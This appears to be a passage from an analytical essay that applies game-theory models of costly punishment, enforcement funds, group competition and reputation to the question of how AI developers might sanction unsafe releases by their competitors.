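In randomly formed groups, an enforcer doesn't know how many others it will meet, and the stable mix is an average across groups. Six permanent developers could instead settle on a particular set of enforcers. Suppose three are enough, and a sanction that costs a lone enforcer 9 costs each of three enforcers 1. None of the three wants to withdraw, because enforcement would then end and all six could return to −14 per period. None of the other three wants to join, because a fourth enforcer would lower the others' costs but gain no extra safety itself. Three enforcers and three second-order free-riders are therefore in equilibrium.

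Each developer would still prefer to be one of the three that don't pay, and there are 20 possible sets of enforcers. As in the volunteer's dilemma, unequal firms may find it easier to settle who enforces. *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* reports an experiment in which players left the punishing to the strongest member without discussing it, even when punishing left that member worse off.

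Enforcement would again break down if developers imitated whoever earned more, since the three free-riders always earn more than the enforcers. An enforcer would also stop if it wrongly believed that a fourth developer was ready to take its place. If one of the three enforcers closed or a new owner took it over, the remaining two would be too few to enforce.

Signalling a willingness to punish should be easier for permanent firms than in Boyd and colleagues' model, which they call a worst case because members of a new group know nothing about one another's past. A developer could signal by writing a right to cut off unsafe customers into its contracts, or by paying for a team that tests competitors' systems. Other developers would discover a bluff at the next unsafe release. But a bluff can last longer when such releases are rarer, so the first signal would still have to cost the developer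 something. Counting willing enforcers in advance also raises the antitrust problem again.

### The option to stay out

In *Via Freedom to Coercion*, Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007) showed that enforcement can also start when people are free to leave the joint venture, in a well-mixed population without relatedness or competition between groups.

In one set of simulations, five members at a time were drawn at random from a population of 100, and each could join a project or stay out. Anyone who stayed out earned 1, whatever the others did. Participants could contribute 1 or nothing. The project tripled the contributions and all participants shared the result equally, so each earned 2 if everyone contributed and 0 if nobody did. In the set-up described in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (2025), staying out has to be worth more than a project without contributors but less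 than one with widespread cooperation. Enforcers contributed and then paid 0.3 to impose a fine of 1 on each free-rider. Strategies spread by imitation, with occasional random switches.

Without enforcers, the population cycled between contributing, free-riding and staying out. Free-riders spread among contributors, and once they were common, people did better by staying out. When most had left, the remaining projects were small. In a project with two participants, each 1 a contributor puts in returns 1.5 to it, so contributing leaves it better off. Contributors then multiplied and projects grew. With more than three participants, each 1 put in returned less than 1 to the contributor, so free-riders spread again.

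Enforcers could enter when most people were staying out, because projects were then small and had few free-riders to punish. Once common, enforcers usually dominated for a long time. But when there were no free-riders, contributors who would never punish earned as much as enforcers and could become common by chance. Free-riders then returned, and the cycle repeated. Without the option to stay out, free-riders took over in the long run, even in a population that started with only enforcers.

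Adding a fine for contributors who failed to punish made little difference, because enforcers, contributors and free-riders were seldom present together. Adding a fine for staying out made it harder for enforcers to become established.

Related models use an institution instead of individual enforcers. In *The take it or leave it option allows small penalties*, the cycle continued under low penalties, but a modest penalty ended it and let cooperation take over. *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation* describes an institution that charges for entry and can ban those who don't pay. In that model, optional participation could overcome a coordination problem in punishment under a much wider range of conditions than compulsory participation could.

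Mathew and Boyd (2008), in *When does optional participation allow the evolution of cooperation?*, showed that Hauert and colleagues' result on the benefits of opting out doesn't apply to every joint venture. In Hauert and colleagues' model, outsiders neither share in the project nor suffer from it, staying out is better than joining a project full of free-riders, and two contributors produce as much per person as five.

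A frontier developer can stop building the most capable systems and instead sell older models or build products on a competitor's model, but its competitors' releases will still affect it. If the other five release unsafely, it still loses 20. Unless its other business earns more than 6, it does better by continuing to build frontier systems and releasing them unsafely too.

If developers' other business does earn more and several of them leave, those that remain still gain 6 from each unsafe release. A smaller group therefore doesn't make safety worthwhile in the example, although it makes contributing worthwhile in Hauert and colleagues' model. Having fewer competitors would only reduce the number of sanctions an enforcer had to impose. Hauert and colleagues give the climate as an example of a good that nobody can opt out of, and they expect widespread defection there. Nobody can opt out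 of public trust in AI either.

Developers can stay out of some ventures, such as joint testing or a program for sharing data about threats, but even there, having that choice may not be enough to sustain cooperation. In *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation*, Nakamaru and Yokoyama (2014) simulated groups in which people judged one another's reputations before joining. Cooperation failed when anyone could join, but lasted when all existing members had to approve a candidate. This supports selective membership for a joint program, but doesn't explain how members would restrain a developer outside it.

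### Why a fund has to punish those who don't pay

In *pooled enforcement*, members pay in advance to fund a common body that imposes sanctions. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) compares this arrangement with individual punishment in an optional project like Hauert and colleagues'.

In the simulations, each member of a fully cooperative group earned 2 without an enforcement fund and 1.3 with one, because everyone paid 0.7 into the fund even when nobody offended. Individual enforcers spend nothing when there is nobody to punish, so a fund is more expensive once cooperation is established.

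If everyone contributes to the project and to the fund, a member that stops paying into the fund saves 0.7 every round, and others will copy it. Individual enforcement declines more slowly, because a member that refuses to punish saves nothing while nobody offends.

But paying in advance also exposes those who don't pay. When enforcers act individually, nobody can tell who would refuse to punish until someone offends. With a fund, non-payers can be identified at once and fined. In the simulations, a free-rider lost 0.7 for each fund member in its group. If the same fine applied to non-payers, a lone non-payer among four members would lose 2.8 and save only 0.7 by not paying.

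In the model, players always copied someone who was doing better and rarely experimented. Fund members dominated only one-seventh of the time if non-payers weren't fined, but permanently if they were. Individual enforcers dominated about 94% of the time in a population of 92, with or without fines for non-punishers. When the two systems competed, individual enforcers won unless the fund fined non-payers, in which case the fund won. If participation was compulsory, free-riders took over under either system.

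Individual enforcement lasts longer in larger populations. If one of *M* enforcers stops punishing while nobody offends, its behavior has a 1/*M* chance of spreading to everyone else. Enforcers prevail for (*M* + 2)/(*M* + 8) of the time, or 57% when *M* is six. Six firms that copied one another would therefore stop punishing much more often than a large population would. A fund that fines non-payers avoids this problem because a firm that stops paying is immediately worse off.

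Perc (2012), in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, asked whether such a fund could also cover its costs. Players occupied a square grid and interacted with their neighbors, and everyone took part. Each player who paid into the fund gave 1. The fund fined every free-rider an amount γ and every cooperator who hadn't paid into it a fraction δ of γ.

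Payers and non-payers contribute the same amount to the public good, so a payer does better only if the fine for not paying exceeds the payment, that is, if δγ > 1. When non-payers faced half the full fine, Perc found that the outcome changed at a full fine of 2. Non-payers eliminated the payers at 1.99, while payers eliminated the non-payers at 2.01. Some first-order free-riders survived in both cases.

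Perc assumed that a fine costs the fund as much as it costs the free-rider. Once non-payers have disappeared, the fund stays solvent if the share of payers is at least γ times the share of free-riders, where γ is the size of the fine. Free-riders can therefore make up at most half the players when the fine is 1, and a third when it is 2. A heavier fine deters more but requires more payers per free-rider. If there are too many free-riders, the fund runs a deficit and needs a loan or outside support.

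Perc writes that even a tiny share of non-payers rules out a sustainable fund. This is because payers and non-payers never coexist in the long run under Perc's rules, so wherever non-payers survive, the payers have died out. The fines on non-payers don't bankrupt the fund.

Six developers could easily check who had paid into a fund. But a fund can fine only firms that accept its authority or depend on something it controls. It could deny non-payers access to shared testing, but losing that access would have to be worse for a firm than paying the contribution. Sigmund and colleagues also left open how members would set up a fund and who would supervise it.

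### Funds that punish the safe

In Salahshour's *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations*, cooperators could pay into a fund that punished defectors, but defectors could also pay into one that punished cooperators, an example of *antisocial punishment*. Each fund multiplied its members' payments and spent part of the result on punishing the other side and part on punishing non-payers on its own side.

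In this model, the total amount of punishment depends on what members have paid and is divided among the defectors, so each defector loses little when few members pay and much more when most do. Suppose groups have nine members, and the fund turns each payment of 1 into 5 units of punishment and spends half on defectors. With one payer and eight defectors who don't pay, each defector loses about 0.3. With eight payers and one defector, the defector loses 20.

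Salahshour's main simulations used a well-mixed population in which nobody could stay out. Apart from random changes, one strategy took over almost completely, so enforcers and free-riders did not settle into a mix. When the returns from contributing to the public good did not cover the contribution, three outcomes were each stable: defectors without a fund, defectors with a fund, and cooperators with a fund. The starting point determined which one the population reached.

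The cooperators' fund did best when both public-good contributions and payments for punishment produced high returns. The fund that punished cooperators won when punishment was powerful but the public good produced little, and also when joining a fund was very cheap. Nobody joined very expensive funds. The cooperators' fund had the best chance when paying into it cost about as much as contributing to the public good.

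A fund did not survive if it spent either nothing or almost everything on punishing non-payers. However, a fund that refunded its contributors when it had nobody to punish could survive without punishing non-payers, because the possible refund gave members a reason to pay. Developers would find a refund easier to arrange than a fine on a company outside the fund.

On a grid where players interacted only with their neighbors, funds of either kind usually needed a higher return on their payments to spread. But where funds did spread, the cooperators' fund won at much lower returns from the public good, so punishment was more likely to fall on defectors.

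These results appear to contradict Sigmund and colleagues, who found that free-riders took over whenever participation was compulsory. Part of the difference may be that Salahshour began with all four strategies equally common, so a quarter of the population already supported the cooperators' fund. His results show that a fund with that much support can win, but not how it would gain that support from almost nothing.

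### Resting mixes, cycles and takeovers

Populations that behave quite differently can have similar average shares of enforcers and free-riders. A *resting mix* is a stable mix of strategies. In a *cycle*, whenever one strategy becomes common, another can spread, so the mix keeps changing. In a *takeover*, one strategy replaces all the others. The table sorts the models by these outcomes.

| Model | Long-run outcome |
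|---|---|
| Boyd and colleagues, benchmark with a threshold of 3 or more | A resting mix of enforcers and non-enforcers, or takeover by non-enforcers, depending on the starting share |
| Hauert and colleagues, option to stay out but no punishment | A cycle of contributors, free-riders and outsiders |
| Hauert and colleagues, option to stay out and punishment | Takeover by enforcers, with occasional collapses |
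| Sigmund and colleagues, optional project, fund ignores non-payers | A cycle |
| Sigmund and colleagues, optional project, fund fines non-payers | Takeover by fund members |
| Perc, sufficient fines for non-payers | Often a resting mix of fund members and first-order free-riders |
| Salahshour, well-mixed population | Takeover by one type, depending on the starting shares |

Sigmund and colleagues' figure of one-seventh for fund members is a share of time. At nearly every moment almost everyone follows the same strategy, and about one-seventh of the time that strategy is to pay into the fund. An observer who averaged over many years might report a stable minority of enforcers that never existed. In Boyd and colleagues' mix, by contrast, enforcers and non-enforcers are present at the same time.

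With only six developers, it would be hard to tell a stable mix of strategies from a cycle using a few years of data, because two enforcers among the six could appear in either. A better test is what happens when an enforcer stops. In a stable mix, enforcement then becomes more worthwhile, and that developer or another one takes it up. In a cycle, others stop too, and enforcement returns only after unsafe releases have become common. If the population has passed a tipping point, enforcement does not return until several developers take it up together.

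## Models with competition between groups

An enforcer earns slightly less than a safe developer that leaves the sanctions to others, and punishment can sustain a harmful rule as easily as a safe one. Group selection might solve both problems. If groups that release safely outcompete, absorb or set an example for groups that don't, enforcement could spread even though each enforcer earns less than others in its own group.

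*The Evolution of Altruistic Punishment* (Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson, 2003) argues that the usual objection to models with competition between groups is much weaker for punishment than for cooperation itself. The objection is that free-riders spread within a group faster than competition between groups can remove them.

### Why weak competition can be enough

When violations are rare, enforcers earn only slightly less than second-order free-riders. In the six-developer example, they earned 0.5 less per period, or 0.05 less when mistakes were rarer. A safe developer gives up 6 per period when nobody imposes sanctions. Competition between groups therefore has to overcome a disadvantage 12 to 120 times smaller to sustain enforcement than to sustain safety without sanctions.

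This works only where enforcers are already common. A lone enforcer among five unsafe developers spends 5 a period on sanctions, so some group must first gain several enforcers in another way.

Competition between groups affects second-order free-riders only indirectly, because they release as safely as enforcers do. Their group starts losing to safer groups only after they have replaced so many enforcers that unsafe releases spread. Enforcers decline slowly, so safe groups may have time to replace collapsed groups before collapsing themselves.

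### How the simulation works

Shin, Vallury and colleagues (2022), in *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection*, rebuilt the 2003 simulation and listed its standard values. There are 128 groups. One starts with enforcers only, and the other 127 start with free-riders only. Each period represents a year and has five steps:

1. Members contribute to a public good or don't. Contributing costs 0.2, and each member gains 0.5 if everyone contributes. Those who mean to contribute fail to do so 2% of the time.
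2. Enforcers punish everyone in their group who didn't contribute. A free-rider surrounded by enforcers loses 0.8, and an enforcer surrounded by free-riders loses 0.2. Both losses shrink in proportion when there are fewer enforcers or free-riders.
3. Each member compares payoffs with another member, who comes from a different group 1% of the time. The higher the other's payoff, the more likely the member is to copy it.
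4. Each group has a 1.5% chance of a contest with another group, and the winner's mix of strategies replaces the loser's. The group with more contributors is more likely to win. If 80% of one group contributes and 30% of the other does, the first wins 75% of the time.
5. Each member has a 1% chance of switching strategy at random.

In a group of enforcers, a second-order free-rider earns only 0.004 more than the rest, because there are few lapses to punish. An enforcer that compares itself with a free-rider copies it about 50.1% of the time. In a fully cooperative group without punishment, a free-rider earns about 0.2 more than the rest, and a contributor making the same comparison copies it about 54% of the time.

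Boyd and his co-authors found that competition between groups could sustain cooperation without punishment only when groups were quite small. With punishment, it could do so in much larger groups, though size still mattered. When a group contains only enforcers and free-riders, enforcers do better than free-riders only if they make up more than 40% of the group. That means at least 9 enforcers in a group of 20 but 41 in a group of 100, which rarely happens by chance.

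Cooperation also increased with more frequent contests and heavier punishment, and decreased when punishing cost more. Shin and colleagues found that cooperation fell when members more often copied people from other groups or switched strategy at random.

The standard contest rate is slow for an industry. One group loses each contest, so a group can expect to lose its way of doing things about once every 133 years.

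### A stable mix made of unstable groups

This mechanism can work without groups taking each other over. *The Evolution of Strong Reciprocity* (Bowles and Gintis, 2003) simulated 20 groups of about 20 members whose enforcers expelled free-riders. Those expelled lived alone, at a disadvantage, until another group admitted them. Selfish members decided how much to shirk by weighing the effort of working against the risk of expulsion, which grew with the share of enforcers in their group.

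The population began with only selfish members. In the long run it had about 37% enforcers, 25% cooperators who never punished and 38% selfish members, and the average shirking rate was 11%. These shares barely differed between runs.

Individual groups were far less steady. Bowles and Gintis followed one group from beginning to end. Its enforcers drove out the selfish members, and cooperators who never punished then replaced the enforcers. With few enforcers left, shirking became profitable again. The group shrank and disbanded after 70 periods, and migrants from the largest groups took over its site. Cooperators who never punished increased their share within groups but lost share when their groups declined. Over thousands of periods, the two effects roughly cancelled out.

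The mix was therefore stable across the population as a whole, even though each group could go through a cycle. Enforcement among six developers in a single market could rise and collapse in the same way.

The number of groups also affected how soon cooperation appeared. With 50 groups, cooperation took about 1,500 periods to appear on average, even when only 0.2% of offspring differed from their parents. With 20 groups and an even smaller share of offspring differing, it took about 30,000. Enforcers rarely became established when groups had more than about 120 members.

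### When being ready to punish has a fixed cost

Cooney (2024), in *Exploring the Evolution of Altruistic Punishment with a PDE Model*, replaced the simulation with an equation for infinitely many, infinitely large groups. This gives an exact value for how strong competition between groups has to be. Let *c* be the cost of cooperating, *p* the loss that a free-rider suffers among enforcers, and *q* a fixed cost that enforcers pay even when nobody offends. If the group with more cooperators tends to win, cooperation without punishment survives when the strength of competition exceeds

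*θc*,

while in groups of enforcers and free-riders it has to exceed only

*θ*(*c* + *q* − *p*).

The factor *θ* is larger when fewer groups start close to full cooperation. The second formula omits the cost of punishing each violation because violations almost disappear when nearly everyone enforces. If *p* is greater than *c* + *q*, free-riders can't invade a group of enforcers, and any amount of competition is enough, provided some groups start with enough enforcers.

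Suppose *c* is 1, *p* is 0.5, *θ* is 1 and the strength of competition is 2. If nobody punishes, cooperators make up 50% of the population on average. With enforcers who pay only for each violation, the share is 75%. But if enforcers also pay a fixed cost of 0.5, the share falls back to 50%.

This is a problem for AI developers because some ways of enforcing safety have a fixed cost. A developer that keeps a team to test competitors' systems pays for it even in years when no competitor releases an unsafe one. If the team costs 2 a period in the six-developer example, the enforcer's disadvantage is 2.5 when mistakes occur 10% of the time and still 2.05 when they occur 1% of the time. A contractual right to cut off unsafe customers fits the original argument better, because it costs little until somebody uses it.

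Cooney also let groups compete on their members' average payoff instead of the share who cooperate. A few enforcers can then weaken their own group, because punishment lowers everyone's payoff before it produces much cooperation. The table shows this for the six-developer example, assuming the unsafe developers don't reform.

| Enforcers among the six (the rest release unsafely) | Average payoff per developer |
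|---|---|
| 0 | −14.0 |
| 1 | −19.2 |
| 2 | −21.3 |
| 3 | −20.5 |
| 4 | −16.7 |
| 5 | −9.8 |
| 6 | 0 |

A group needs five enforcers to do better than a group with none, so partial enforcement would lose if groups competed on profit. Each additional enforcer would help if groups competed on their safety record instead.

In some of Cooney's cases with a high fixed cost, heavier punishment lowered the long-run average payoff. This happened only under contest rules that compare groups against the worst payoff any group could have, and not under two other rules, so it may be due more to how the model scores a contest than to punishment.

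When Cooney included cooperators who never punish and a small fixed cost, enforcers prevailed under moderate competition between groups, but cooperators who never punish prevailed under strong competition. So punishment is most useful when competition between groups is too weak to sustain cooperation alone. The equation leaves out movement between groups, which most threatens the mechanism.

### Adding the option to stay out

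Hauert and colleagues had shown that the option to stay out of a joint project can help enforcers get started. Shin and colleagues added this option to the 2003 simulation, with a fixed payoff for those who took it. For comparison, a contributor who isn't punishing anyone earns 0.8 when nobody else contributes and 1.3 when everyone does.

In groups of 80 or more, the option to stay out increased cooperation when its payoff was between 0.8 and 1.0, with the largest increase at 0.95. At 1.05, cooperation dropped sharply because enforcers left along with the free-riders. In groups of 20 to 60, the option did not increase cooperation at any payoff.

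Shin and colleagues suspect that profitable behavior spreads more slowly through large groups, so the groups stay different from one another for longer. They didn't test this. Whatever the reason, the result doesn't support the idea that an exit option would help a small group of developers, even if they could escape the harm from their competitors' releases.

### Objections to group selection

Competition between groups can spread cooperation only if the groups differ in how much they cooperate. When a group with 20% cooperators loses to one with 80%, cooperation in the losing group quadruples, but it changes little if the winner has 30%. Migration and copying across groups erase these differences, and the standard simulation preserves them by assuming that 99% of comparisons take place within a group.

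Another objection is that free-riders may punish too. Powers, Taylor and Bryson (2012), in *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations*, modeled groups that formed at random, grew according to their members' payoffs and then dispersed. Without punishment, cooperation evolved only in groups of fewer than 9. When cooperators could punish free-riders, it evolved in groups of up to 13, and cooperators who punished coexisted with those who didn't. When free-riders could also punish cooperators, groups again had to be smaller than 9, and when only free-riders could punish, smaller than 7.

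Keeping groups together for longer helped enforcers, because groups that began with enough of them stayed cooperative and outgrew the rest. In a large group, enforcers had to make up more than a third of the members to hold out against free-riders who didn't punish, and about 58% to hold out against free-riders who did. When free-riders punished, competition between groups still favored cooperation, but fewer groups started with enough enforcers to benefit.

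Lehmann and co-authors (2007) attribute the apparent success of group selection to relatedness. If offspring stay in their parents' group, an enforcer's neighbors tend to share its traits, so much of the benefit of enforcement goes to other enforcers. Powers and colleagues cite the same work for the point that enforcement may be stable only if punishing and cooperating are inherited together. Otherwise, cooperators who never punish gradually accumulate.

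Bowles and Gintis tested how much of the enforcement in their simulation was due to relatedness. On average, members of a group were related to about 10% of the others. When they scattered all offspring among the groups at random, the share of enforcers fell from about 37% to 22%, and the shirking rate rose from 11% to 24%. Relatedness therefore explained a good part of the enforcement, but enforcers survived without it.

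Defenders of group selection reply that people acquire norms mainly by learning. Migration mixes genes between groups, but it leaves differences in norms intact when newcomers adopt local practice. Competition can also be peaceful. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* lists copying prestigious groups and moving into successful ones as alternatives to conquest and extinction.

The reply removes the need for family ties, but enforcers must still be concentrated in particular groups. If they were spread evenly across groups, their sanctions would benefit enforcers and free-riders alike, regardless of how people had acquired the norm.

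The experimental evidence is mixed. *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* (Rebers and Koopmans, 2012) found that people were more willing to punish free-riders in their own group when it was competing with another, but no more willing to punish cooperators. This fits the theory that punishment evolved through competition between groups. But *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?* (Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues, 2012) compared the theory that punishment exists to maintain group norms with the theory that it exists to increase the punisher's own gains from cooperation. Where their predictions differed, people behaved as the second theory predicted. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* showed that punishment can also evolve without competition between groups.

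### What could count as a group of developers

Nobody designed these models to describe companies, so applying them to AI developers is an inference. The models require groups that differ in how safely they release AI systems, practices that don't spread freely between groups, and groups that do better because they are safer. Six developers in one market don't meet these conditions, because they form a single group with no other group to compete against.

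Suppose instead that the six developers form two groups of three. One group releases safely, the other doesn't, and nobody imposes sanctions. If harm stays within the group responsible, each unsafe developer gains 6 from its own release and loses 8 from the group's other two releases, ending at −2. Each safe developer ends at 0, so the safe group is ahead. But if harm spreads worldwide, each safe developer loses 12 from the three unsafe releases while each unsafe developer still ends at −2, so competition would favor the unsafe group.

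The safe group does better only if an unsafe release harms an outsider less than a sixth as much as it harms an insider. A release that damages public trust in AI would probably harm outsiders more than that.

Buyers and regulators could change this by judging each group as a whole. If their preference for the safe group gave each of its members more than 10 extra per period, that group would do better even with worldwide harm. Hospitals or governments might buy only from developers covered by a particular standard, and a regulator might approve those developers' systems faster.

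Practices would also have to stay within their groups. With two groups of three, each developer has two competitors inside its group and three outside. If it watched all five equally, 60% of its comparisons would be with developers outside its group, compared with 1% in the standard simulation. Employees who change jobs bring methods with them, although they may also adopt their new employer's. An investor with stakes in both groups gains little when one outcompetes the other, and may encourage the same release practices in both.

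A national industry is perhaps the most obvious candidate for a group. Its developers share laws and a government, which can make them differ from developers elsewhere, and borders slow the movement of staff. But harm crosses borders easily, and a government that wants its industry to lead may reward speed over safety. Competition between countries would then select for faster releases, and developers might punish those who held back. Very few countries have frontier developers, whereas the simulations have 20 to 128 groups. With only two groups, a single contest could eliminate the only alternative.

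Companies in the same supply chain, such as a model developer, its computing providers and the businesses that build on its models, have a more direct interest in each other's conduct. If a model fails, the companies that built products on it lose customers too. But supply chains overlap. Cursor, for example, offered models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and competing developers can rent computing power from the same provider. A company may therefore belong to several groups at once and have little reason to favor the safest.

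Developers that sign a safety agreement with consequences come closest to meeting the models' conditions. The agreement is designed to make their release practices differ from other developers', and they could admit newcomers only with existing members' approval and expel members that break the rules. If buyers treated membership as evidence of safety, one member's unsafe release would hurt the other members' sales, so they would have a reason to punish it. But if members can leave at will, the agreement cannot keep a developer that expects to earn more outside it. And if every frontier developer signed, there would be no competing group, and enforcement would again depend on whatever sustained it within a single group.

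## Models with reputation

If all frontier developers belong to one group, competition between groups can't make up for what an enforcer loses, but a reputation might. In the six-developer example, an enforcer earns 0.5 less per period than a safe developer that leaves the sanctions to others. Both can earn a reputation for releasing safely, so a reputation for enforcing must be worth at least another 0.5 per period to make up the difference.

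The enforcer imposes a sanction about once every two periods and loses 1 each time. If observers learn of every sanction, each one must bring the enforcer at least 1 later to make up for that loss. If they learn of only half, each sanction they learn of must bring in at least 2, because it must also make up for one they missed. If mistakes fall to 1% of periods, observers who learn of half the sanctions hear of one only about every 40 periods, which gives them little evidence for judging the enforcer.

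According to the review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, whether building a reputation is worthwhile depends on the size of the population, the number of future interactions, and how reliably information travels and predicts cooperation. Six permanent developers can keep track of one another and expect to interact for years. Reliable information is harder to get because not every sanction is visible.

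### Being known to punish

*The evolution of punishment through reputation* (dos Santos, Rankin and Wedekind, 2011) shows mathematically that punishing can benefit the punisher in the long run if people are more likely to help a known punisher. Punishment could still evolve in simulations with up to 40 more complex strategies.

In *Emergence of responsible sanctions without second order free riders*, Hilbe and Traulsen (2012) worked out how widely others must know a punisher's policy. In their game, chance makes one of two players the donor and the other the recipient. The donor can give up *c* so that the recipient gains *b*. The recipient can then give up *k* to fine the donor, and may have a policy of punishing donors who refuse to help, donors who help, both or neither. With probability λ, the donor knows this policy in advance. Some donors ignore this information, while *opportunists*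 who know the policy help only if the recipient punishes refusals alone.

Suppose opportunists refuse to help anyone whose policy they don't know. A recipient that punishes refusals gains *b* when the donor knows this and loses *k* when the donor doesn't. In a large population, punishing therefore pays when

λ > *k*/(*b* + *k*).

The cost of helping and the size of the fine have little effect on this threshold, as long as the fine is large enough to deter refusals. In a population of 80 with *b* at 4 and *k* at 1, the threshold was about 19%. Donors refused to help below it, but above it recipients almost immediately started punishing refusals, and donors started helping. If players always copied whoever earned more and rarely experimented, the population was cooperative about 90% of the time.

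This is a takeover because the strategies don't coexist for long. Second-order free-riders can't easily spread, since opportunists stop helping recipients they know don't punish. Cooperation breaks down only if donors happen to stop using their information and recipients then happen to stop punishing. The model also explains how enforcement could begin. Opportunism doesn't lower a player's payoff while nobody punishes, so it can spread by chance. Once it has spread, a lone punisher does better than everyone else.

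Hilbe and Traulsen also tested a version in which punishing lowered the punisher's payoff as much as the target's, as if every target retaliated. This raised the threshold to about 40%, but above it recipients still learned to punish refusals.

A donor's help is shared by everyone in the group, so each member gets less as the group grows, and the threshold rises. The threshold was 45% for groups of five with the researchers' standard values. The table applies their reasoning to developers that release safely only when they know a particular competitor will sanction them. It keeps the total harm to competitors from an unsafe release at 20 and the cost of a sanction at 1, or 9 with retaliation.

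| Number of developers | Harm to each competitor | How often the others must know an enforcer's policy | The same if every target retaliates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 20% | 69% |
| 11 | 2 | 33% | 82% |
| 21 | 1 | 50% | 90% |

But group size may be less of an obstacle than this suggests. In *Reputation based on punishment rather than generosity allows for evolution of cooperation*, dos Santos and Wedekind (2015) compared reputations for punishing and for generosity in a group game, and found that a reputation for punishing allowed cooperation to evolve in sizable groups.

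A bigger problem is that the enforcer's competitors share the benefits of deterrence. In a two-player game, a donor can help a known punisher and refuse someone else, so only the punisher benefits from its reputation. But an unsafe release harms all competitors alike, so a known enforcer protects second-order free-riders as much as itself. Developers therefore face the volunteer's dilemma again, in which one may enforce while the others watch.

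Others also have to find out about past sanctions, which may take effort. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* suggests that punishment can still deter when people have to pay to observe recent punishments. Alternatively, the punisher can pay to spread the news. In *Making an Example*, Cimpeanu and Han (2020) modeled punishers who advertise each punishment and defectors who cooperate with a punisher after seeing its warning. They distinguish this from reputation because the players are otherwise anonymous.

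In one of their settings, two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gains 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Punishing costs 1, and advertising the punishment costs another 1, so a punisher who advertises loses 3 against a defector who ignores warnings but earns 1 against one who heeds them. When such punishers are rare, they earn more than defectors as long as fewer than a quarter of the population ignores warnings.

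This calculation leaves out the encounter in which the punisher makes an example of another player. The omission hardly matters in an infinitely large population, but for a developer with five competitors, that encounter would be a fifth of the total.

### Punishing to win trust

Customers or partners may also learn something about a developer from the sanctions it imposes. In *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) proposed that people punish selfishness partly to show that they aren't selfish themselves. In their model, some players do best by being trustworthy and others by exploiting their partners, and a potential partner can't tell which is which. Punishing works as a signal if trustworthy players lose less by it, on balance, than exploitative ones do.

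Suppose a developer earns an extra 5 if customers trust it. A safe developer that spends 1 on a sanction to win this trust gains 4 overall. An unsafe developer that does the same draws attention to its own systems, and if this leads to a sanction of 8 against it, it loses 4 overall. In equilibrium, only safe developers impose sanctions, so customers are right to trust those that do.

If customers learn of a sanction with probability *s*, a safe developer expects to gain 5*s* from imposing it, so sanctioning leaves the developer better off only if customers learn of more than one sanction in five. If they learn of half, its expected net gain is 1.5. But if an unsafe developer can sanction others without extra risk, it can win trust in the same way, and customers can no longer tell from a sanction whether the developer imposing it is safe.

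Jordan and colleagues tested their model with economic games. Observers trusted players who had punished selfishness more than players who hadn't, and the punishers did behave in a more trustworthy way. When players could also show their good character by helping someone directly, they punished less often, and observers gave punishment less weight.

Developers can also demonstrate safety directly, by publishing their own test results or admitting outside auditors. A second-order free-rider can do this just as well as an enforcer. If customers find such evidence more convincing than a sanction against a competitor, they will reward safe conduct but not enforcement, and the enforcer's payoff will still be 0.5 lower per period than the free-rider's.

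Other studies cast doubt on how much trust punishers can win. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* found that people in an experimental game did not use punishment to compete for partners. *Punishment in the public goods game is evaluated negatively* found that observers disapproved of punishment whatever the free-rider's reason for not cooperating. *Both Loved and Feared* found that observers considered people who punished on others' behalf both likeable and formidable, but suggested that only dominant people may benefit from this. Among developers, that could limit the benefit to firms strong enough to survive retaliation.

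Commercial rivalry makes the signal harder to interpret, because observers may see a sanction as an attack on a competitor if it wins the sanctioner customers. The sanctioner provides better evidence of good faith if it gives up revenue without winning the offender's customers, or if it publishes equally critical tests of its own systems.

### Withholding help

Punishing others doesn't always leave the punisher worse off. Panchanathan and Boyd (2004), in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*, modeled groups whose members could contribute to a joint project and then repeatedly help one another. Contributors were in good standing, and they refused to help members who hadn't contributed. Refusing spared them the effort of helping, so second-order free-riders, who contributed but kept helping non-contributors, were worse off than those who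 refused.

*Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) describes how a good reputation attracts help even from strangers. Exclusion from this help works as a penalty only if the help is worth more than the gains from free-riding and potential helpers know who has a bad reputation.

Suppose a cyberattack hits one of the six developers, chosen at random, each period. Each of the others can send the victim data about the attack, which lowers the sender's payoff by 1 and raises the victim's by 10. A developer in good standing receives an average of 8.3 a period from this help. If the others refuse to help a developer for as long as it releases unsafely, it gains 6 from its release but loses the 8.3. Each developer that refuses to help a victim in bad standing saves 1.

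If each developer knows about the offender's conduct with probability *s*, the offender expects to lose 8.3*s*, so the threat works only if *s* is above 0.72. If the others learn of half of all unsafe releases, the offender expects to lose about 4.2 and keeps releasing unsafely.

When the threat of losing help works, all six developers release safely and help one another in equilibrium, and nobody has to impose a costly sanction. But developers may not make help depend on safe releases. If most of them judge a competitor only by whether it helps when asked, a developer that refuses to help an unsafe competitor loses its good standing.

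Observers therefore have to know why a developer refused. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* describes a simple rule that scores people by how often they have helped others. Such a rule treats refusing to help an offender the same as refusing out of selfishness. A developer could explain its refusal publicly, but a selfish developer could give the same explanation.

The saving also depends on what the developer withholds. A developer saves something by refusing to send free data, but most of the sanctions available to developers are more like refusing to trade.

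### Punishment of safe developers

The models described so far assume that observers want to reward those who punish wrongdoing. But a developer could also build a reputation for attacking safe competitors. Hauert and colleagues' model of optional joint projects allowed enforcers to punish only free-riders. *The evolution of antisocial punishment in optional public goods games* (Rand and Nowak, 2011) removed this restriction. Hilbe and Traulsen report that antisocial punishment could then prevent both cooperation and the punishment of free-riders from evolving, even in a well-mixed population.

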